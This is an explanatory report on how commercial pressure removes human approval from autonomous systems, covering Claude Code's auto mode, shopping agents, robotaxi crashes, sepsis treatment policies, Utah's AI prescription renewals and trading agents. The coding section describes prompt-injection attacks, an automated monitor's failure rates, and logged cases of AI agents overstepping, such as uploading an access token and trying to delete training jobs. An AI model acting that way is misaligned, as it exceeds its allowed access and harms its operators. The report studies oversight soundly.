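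Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in a coding environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

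The testers had no project of their own to lose, so the study probably overstates how careless developers are with their own work, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful. The lack of stakes does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had nothing to lose at the beginning either.

Approval works better when people make fewer, larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. A company that wants to keep a person in charge could therefore drop most small requests and ask for approval of the plan and the few irreversible actions.

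### Replacing the reviewer with software

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The system lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, go to a second model, which compares them with the user's request and a list of forbidden kinds of action. The second model does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

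Reinforcement learning on coding tasks helps make agents like Claude Code capable enough to run for hours. The limits on what it may do come instead from permission rules that engineers wrote and a reviewing model that follows written instructions.

In the 1,053 trials, a tired reviewer added little to such a check. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. People would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, but both tended to overlook the same commands.

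Removing people also lets agents do more, which offsets part of the safety gain. The testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through, almost eight times the software's 11%. If agents issued eight times as many commands under auto mode, and the same proportion were dangerous, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. However, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and its users may well start giving it bigger jobs.

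The check looked weaker on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

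Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that constant permission requests don't make people safer, but he wants more independent evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded. These came from 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the evaluators had optimised them against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the current one. Willison would rather keep agents away from data or tools they could use to do serious harm.

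Anthropic has a commercial interest in long, uninterrupted sessions, since they use more computing. But it ran its tests first and published them a week before the change, so this is not a clear case of a company dropping approval before it had safety data. It also left auto mode optional at first for its enterprise customers. Anthropic did set a low bar by comparing the software with people clicking through requests rather than with a better-designed form of approval. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with all permission checks switched off, and for those users auto mode adds a safeguard.

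### Agents that spend their users' money

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using any accounts the user connects. Some people already delegate this much to AI. In an international survey by the consultancy EY, 16% said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% had used an agent to buy something. The answers depend heavily on what respondents count as intervention.

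User approval works better for shopping than for coding. Someone whose agent makes three purchases a week gets three requests, each with a price and a product that anyone can judge in a few seconds. With so few requests, approval need not become routine. If the agent also asked about every email and calendar entry, the user would sooner start approving requests without checking them, and could miss a bad purchase among many harmless requests.

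When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the user bears most of the loss. The user also decides whether the agent needs approval to buy, and so has a good reason to keep that requirement, at least for large sums. An email the agent sends in the user's name can hurt other people, who had no say in how the agent was set up.

### Why software went first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The count exaggerates the lead, because one coding job can involve hundreds of small actions. In McKinsey's survey, slightly more organisations were scaling agents in IT and knowledge management than in software engineering. But agents do more work with less approval in coding than in any other field.

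People can check an agent's code quickly because a program can run a project's tests in seconds, while a manager may have to wait a year to learn whether an agent negotiated a good contract. Most code changes are also easy to reverse, since programmers use version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without a check because people can inspect and undo the edits later.

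The same tests also provide the reward in training, so they make the agent more reliable as well as reducing the need for approval. In fields without quick automatic checks, agents will probably improve more slowly, and their mistakes take longer to find.

These advantages weaken once code reaches a live system. Tests can miss faults, and the failures that VentureBeat's respondents reported came from agents and features that had passed them. Version control doesn't protect anything outside the code. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour records that one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another tried to alter a production database. In a later case, an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

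## How has commercial pressure shaped driverless cars?

The main purpose of a robotaxi is to remove the driver. If a taxi driver costs $25 an hour and completes two trips an hour, a driverless car saves $12.50 per trip, whereas the company managing rented flats saved $5 per decision by doing without its dispatcher. When the car makes a mistake, part of the harm falls on pedestrians, cyclists and road workers who did not choose to ride in it. If the 2021 argument is right, we would expect robotaxi companies to be especially tempted to deploy too soon.

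Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each had a safety crisis serious enough to leave a detailed public record. These records describe the technical failures well but contain much less about why the companies took the risks they did.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

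The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and hard braking would have stopped it in under 30 metres. But the software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

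Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car. Uber said the second person was there to record data, not to watch the road, but a colleague in the car would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television. Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

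The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It attributed Uber's contribution, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, to an inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving unit had no safety department or safety manager. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

In *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (2018), Wakabayashi of the New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's cars were failing to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo was reporting about 5,600 miles in California, though the two companies counted interventions differently. At the time, Uber wanted to launch a driverless service by the end of 2018, and its staff were preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive.

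Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one when the car could barely drive 13 miles without help, which is good evidence that it reduced human supervision too early. The launch date or Waymo's lead may plausibly have caused the decision, but this is conjecture, because the NTSB did not investigate it and Uber gave another reason. The crash also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, since engineers themselves chose to delay braking and disable the Volvo system.

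Uber took three inexpensive precautions before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and removed the one-second delay before its own software could brake in an emergency. It sold the self-driving unit two years later.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran cars in San Francisco with nobody inside to take over. On 10 August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its active fleet.

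On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after such a collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Officials learned about the first impact straight away but not about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event without explaining it. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The lawyers did not find that Cruise intended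 to deceive anyone. They blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting press reports that Cruise had caused the accident. In a later settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company stopped driverless operations everywhere. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

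The evidence of rivalry is more direct for Cruise than for Uber. General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025. In *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators* (2023), Mickle, Metz and Lu of the New York Times reported that company insiders blamed Cruise's problems on a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber dominated its smaller rival Lyft.

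But rivalry does not explain every part of the failure, since a company in no hurry could also have overlooked the possibility of a person under the car. Competition more convincingly explains how widely Cruise deployed before finding such gaps. It may also help explain the silence, since Cruise needed its permits to keep up with Waymo, although the lawyers put more weight on its concern for its public image.

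### Waymo's freeway problem, 2026

Waymo has moved more slowly than either of them. Work on its cars began in 2009, but it didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, in the Phoenix area. It began taking passengers on freeways in late 2025. Freeways matter commercially because they make many trips much faster, particularly those to airports.

Waymo has also had persistent trouble with lanes closed for construction. The company described the first two rounds of this trouble in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives details of the third.

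| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or construction zones | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars drove past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, which drove between the cones | A freeway pause, then new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents | A nationwide freeway pause, with no software fix by 30 November |

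In May, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update gave construction zones higher priority, made the cars better at recognising them and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had strayed into a zone, restoring a little human supervision. Waymo trains its driving network partly by reinforcement learning, but it is unclear from the filing whether any faulty priorities came from training or from rules that engineers wrote.

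Waymo began gradually returning cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update. At the end of July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning.

On 27 October, in the middle of the third series of incidents, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new service. Three of its cars then drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, on 5 November according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, briefly using the shoulder.

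On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's commercial service and driverless testing from California's freeways (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The spokesperson added that the incidents of 18 May had led to restrictions and corrections, and that the new incidents came after these. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has solved the problem.

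Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in the rest of the country as well. It had used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its robotaxis continued to operate on other roads.

### Two recalls and two fleet sizes

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, both described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Such a recall is a formal admission of a safety defect, which Waymo can usually correct with a software update while keeping the cars. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal but then lost sight of the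 officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second defect on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

News reports gave two figures for the number of cars in the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions one report with 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The lower figure matches Waymo's filing for the June recall, which covered only cars built up to 19 May that had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. The higher figure fits the November recalls, which cover the fifth and sixth generations. The report with 3,871 most likely repeated the June number.

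Some of the 617 extra cars may be older types that Waymo added after May, rather than sixth-generation ones. Its fleet was certainly growing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on cars that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop, covered 3,791 vehicles in early May. A year earlier, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212, though it counted only cars that had run an older version of the software.

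Waymo has had trouble with another repair. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could move off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair worked, since most of the violations it is looking at happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software. In both the freeway and the school bus cases, Waymo evidently believed it had solved a problem, and its cars then made similar mistakes on real roads.

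Waymo's return to freeways in June and its expansion in October are consistent with commercial pressure, as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were competing for the same passengers. The June filing lists the software changes but contains no test results and no standard that the cars had to meet before they went back. But Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in April and May, and its November pause went well beyond what California required. No public document links the June return to a rival or a deadline. The record shows that Waymo trusted its repairs too soon, but overconfidence would explain that just as well as competition does.

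### Waymo's crash record

However, Waymo has a crash record that neither Uber nor Cruise could match. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over the 56.7 million miles the cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. To make the comparison fair, they calculated how often human drivers crash on similar streets in the same cities.

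Compared with the human rate, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The last figure is based on only two crashes, when about 13 would be expected at the human rate, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 99%, though even a 39% reduction would be a major improvement.

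Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with those for human-driven cars. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Claims avoid one weakness of police reports, which miss many minor crashes.

Waymo now says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. By August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles, nearly four times the distance in the peer-reviewed study. But Waymo employees wrote that study and took part in the insurance one, and there are limits to what either can show:

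- **Freeways.** The 2025 study compared driving on ordinary streets. It contains no evidence about how the cars behave at freeway speed beside a road crew.
- **Deaths.** Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 200 million miles of average driving would bring about 2.4. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 9% chance of getting through that distance without a single death.
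- **Other drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or 17 years old. Beating it is not the same as beating a sober professional.
- **Near misses.** Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes, so those eleven incidents would not appear in a crash rate at all.

The last of these explains how Waymo can have an excellent safety record and still alarm the DMV. A car that drives into a work zone on a night when nobody is standing in the lane avoids a crash by luck, but the crash rate counts this the same as driving safely. The failures are also correlated, as when seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May.

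A single injury can be equally hard to interpret. On 28 January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)). Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the crash is evidence in the car's favour. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and a model that starts from the car's actual speed doesn't account for that.

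### Tesla and its safety monitors

Tesla has been under more visible deadline pressure than any of the others, mostly from deadlines it set itself. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of each as a safety monitor and could stop the car, so the cars were supervised rather than fully autonomous. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit for driverless service, an employee sat behind the wheel.

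Musk then said that by the end of 2025 the service might reach half the US population and the Austin cars would operate without monitors. Tesla missed the first target by a wide margin. It began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car on 22 January 2026, about three weeks late, but most of its cars there still carried one.

The public data do not show that Tesla was ready. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA by that time, over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Nearly all of that driving took place with a monitor on board. The count includes minor contacts and crashes that other drivers caused, so it is not comparable with figures for police-reported crashes. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of the crashes, whereas Waymo generally publishes its own. Outsiders therefore could not tell which crashes were the software's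 fault, or how often a monitor had prevented one.

Deadline pressure led Tesla to launch a small supervised service first and a driverless one later. The company met its launch date by keeping a person in the car. The removal of monitors fits the 2021 prediction better than the launch does, because it came soon after a public deadline and without published evidence that the cars no longer needed them. Tesla may have had such evidence internally, and it limited the possible harm by beginning with only a few cars.

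### Can waiting cost more lives?

About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay means some deaths that they could have prevented, and a regulator who insists on near-perfection will cause more harm than one who accepts some accidents.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve, the early policy nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because cars on the road gather experience and so improve sooner.

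The argument that delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers when they launch, which nobody can know at that point. Without its operator, Uber's 2018 test car would almost certainly have been more dangerous than an average driver, so each month of delay in putting it on the road unsupervised would have saved lives.

An early accident can also delay the later, safer cars. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would be involved in about 12 deaths. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers at first, launching a year early prevents 1.2 deaths. If they are 50% safer by the following year, they would prevent six deaths that year. But if the early launch adds a 20% chance of a scandal that keeps the fleet off the road for that second year, it leads to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 more deaths on average, which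 cancels the benefit. Cruise's service never recovered from its scandal, so a 20% chance of a one-year interruption may be too optimistic for a company that rushes.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that a company doesn't have to launch a whole fleet at once. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover five million miles. At the human rate, that means 0.06 deaths a year, so cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would add another 0.06. A company can learn almost nothing about deaths from five million miles, but it can find many ordinary faults. Starting small, as both Waymo and Tesla did, therefore provides much of the benefit of early experience at little risk. The danger grows when a company adds cars before it has learned from the ones it already runs, or moves to a new kind of road because its cars did well on the old one.

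Who bears the risk also matters. We mostly can't identify the people whom safer cars save, while a road worker on Route 101 faces a danger that an ordinary driver, who usually notices the cones, would not impose. Keeping Waymo off freeways lengthens its passengers' trips, but reduces safety only if they drive themselves instead. The case for waiting is strong on freeways while the cars keep driving into work zones. It is much weaker on city streets, where a long record suggests that replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would injure more people.

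The harm caused by delaying driverless cars does not justify haste by every company. Once Waymo offers safe rides in a city, a rival that launches there a year early saves lives only if its cars replace human drivers whom Waymo would not have replaced. If the rival's cars are less safe than Waymo's and it mostly takes passengers from Waymo, launching early adds deaths while the rival gains market share.

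## How far has autonomy gone in medicine, finance and industrial plants?

A driving company can let its policy crash a simulated car a million times, but no simulator reproduces a critically ill patient, a volatile market or an ageing cooling plant nearly as well. Developers in these fields therefore train their systems largely on records of what people did, or cautiously in real operation. The fields also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A wrong prescription harms the patient, a badly timed trade loses money for the bank or its client, and an overheated data centre costs mainly its owner.

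### Learning treatment from old records

In septic shock, an infection drives a patient's blood pressure dangerously low. Every few hours, doctors decide how much fluid to give and what dose of drugs to use to narrow the blood vessels, and they may not learn for weeks whether the patient will live. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues treated this as a reinforcement learning problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Using the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, they sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, and allowed one decision every four hours. The reward was positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. The resulting policy was a table rather than a neural network, so this was not deep reinforcement learning.

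The researchers couldn't ethically run an untested policy on patients. They had to estimate how well it would have done from records of what doctors did, which is called off-policy evaluation. A common estimate is

$$\hat{V}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}\qquad\text{where}\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here *Gᵢ* is the return for patient *i*, π is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step *t*, and *b* is the probability that doctors would choose it. Suppose doctors start a drug early in one in four similar cases, and the new policy would always do so. Each patient who got the drug early then counts four times, and the others don't count at all.

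The weights multiply over successive decisions, so the number of usable records falls quickly. If a policy always picks one dose and doctors pick the same one 70% of the time, they agree on all of 18 decisions in only 0.16% of cases, so about 16 out of 10,000 records would support the estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) raised this problem in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, and also asked whether such systems have all the information that doctors act on.

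Missing information can make a useless treatment look good. Suppose a drug has no effect, and half the patients look sicker at the bedside, but nobody records this. Of these patients, 50% die, compared with 20% of the others. Doctors give the drug early to 80% of the healthier-looking patients and 20% of the sicker-looking ones. In the records, 26% of the patients treated early die, compared with 44% of those treated late. A policy trained on these records would learn to treat everyone early. Off-policy evaluation would wrongly estimate that this saves many lives, and more records of the same kind would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

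Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy would have chosen. This result is encouraging, but hidden differences between patients could also produce it.

### Vasopressin and the missing trial

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. Later work addressed the narrower question of when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to make this decision using the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then evaluated it on records from more than 200 other hospitals. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms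 per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' timing matched the policy. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this means about 35% would. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller benefit, a 5% lower risk of death, which would reduce 40% to 38%. The uncertainty range runs from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors on reading such studies, therefore recommends caution about the OVISS result. It also notes that vasopressin's effect may depend on timing, in which case trials designed with little attention to timing would understate what a good policy could achieve.

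A randomised trial called VASSPR should help show whether starting vasopressin earlier is better. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, hospitals start the drug at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4, and doctors may depart from the assigned threshold. The learned policy's median threshold lies between the two. Better results at the lower threshold would support earlier treatment but wouldn't show that a policy tailored to each patient beats a simple rule.

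Researchers have tried learned treatment policies on patients in a few small studies. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an insulin-dosing policy on 16 hospital patients under doctors' supervision. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that fall ordinary hospital care would have achieved.

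The policies for septic shock have remained recommendations on paper. The evidence for them is weak, and so is the commercial incentive to use them. An intensive-care unit needs a doctor at the bedside anyway, so automating one dose decision saves perhaps a minute or two of wages, while a mistake can kill the patient.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

The doctor's approval makes up most of the cost of renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, allowing its AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. State officials waived rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

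In its proposal, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic describes several AI agents that apply clinical guidelines and were trained on established medical protocols. The system is not known to use a learned treatment policy, though reinforcement learning may have helped train the underlying language models, as it now often does. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in further training, which could later bring the system closer to a learned policy.

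A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system checks a national prescription database and either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The agreement removes human approval in stages:

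| Phase | Which decisions doctors review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Even if the first 250 renewals were all free of dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The state seems to have become stricter since. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before it can leave phase one. If all 2,250 were free of dangerous errors, the upper limit on the overall error rate would fall to 0.13%, but the limit for any single class would still be 1.2%.

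Doctors were approving every renewal by Utah's AI prescribing system in January, when Fortune (2026) announced that AI was prescribing there with "no doctor required". They were still doing so in July, when Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. By the end of September, the system had received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600, according to figures in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If the state counts only completed renewals, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached 250 by then.

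### What the Utah results can show

Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 65. They considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the underlying percentages.

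Doctronic prefers to cite a 97% agreement rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that this figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The company asked for a second opinion only when the first doctor had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second opinions are reasonable because doctors disagree with one another, but a fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor.

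The doctors who reviewed the renewals also worked for Doctronic and judged them on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not learn of it. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests, but researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The AI asks whether patients have had the appropriate tests, but a patient may not remember or may not know the result.

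Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns about 13 renewals. If these were among the fewer than 600 completed, they make up more than 2%. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but doctors could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so this is weak evidence of what would happen without their approval. Utah has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the data. The Utah Department of Commerce's three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit yet.

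### A $4 fee

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes to review a renewal, each review costs $5, more than the fee. If doctors reviewed only 10% of renewals, as phase three allows, the average review cost per renewal would fall to $0.50. At this price, the service probably makes money only once the company removes human approval, unless renewals attract enough customers to its $39 video visits.

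The company also gains when the AI refers fewer patients to doctors. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where the AI has been overcautious. The state's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

It is unclear who would pay for a mistake. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a source who says Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable. But researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic say the terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but it also exempts the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient. Without that record, a patient may find it harder to prove what went wrong.

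Delays in renewing prescriptions can also harm patients. The company's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. A person who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment is available may be worse off than one whose renewal nobody checked. However, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that some doctors use the end of a prescription as an occasion to examine the patient, and an instant renewal removes that occasion.

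Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme in April. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That argument applies only to phase one. The state has also approved further pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's AI writes first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors must still review every case in that pilot, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Utah is therefore good evidence of commercial pressure to remove doctors' approval, but so far the regulator has decided how quickly that happens.

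### Agents that execute trades

A pension fund that offered a million shares all at once would push the price down, so its bank's software splits the order into small pieces and decides when to offer each one and at what price. The task suits reinforcement learning because the agent can observe the time left, the shares left and other traders' offers, and its reward can be the price it achieves relative to a benchmark. Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns tested this approach on 18 months of Nasdaq records in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006).

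In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues could list only a few commercial uses of deep reinforcement learning, including J.P. Morgan's LOXM. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues at the bank wrote in 2018 that they were already running a second generation of software, trained by reinforcement learning, that placed orders by choosing from a limited set of actions.

The incentive to let trading systems act without approval is very strong. A 0.01% improvement on a $50 million order is worth $5,000, and an offer can be out of date within milliseconds, before a person could approve it. The system therefore places each small order autonomously, but people still decide what to sell, how much and by when.

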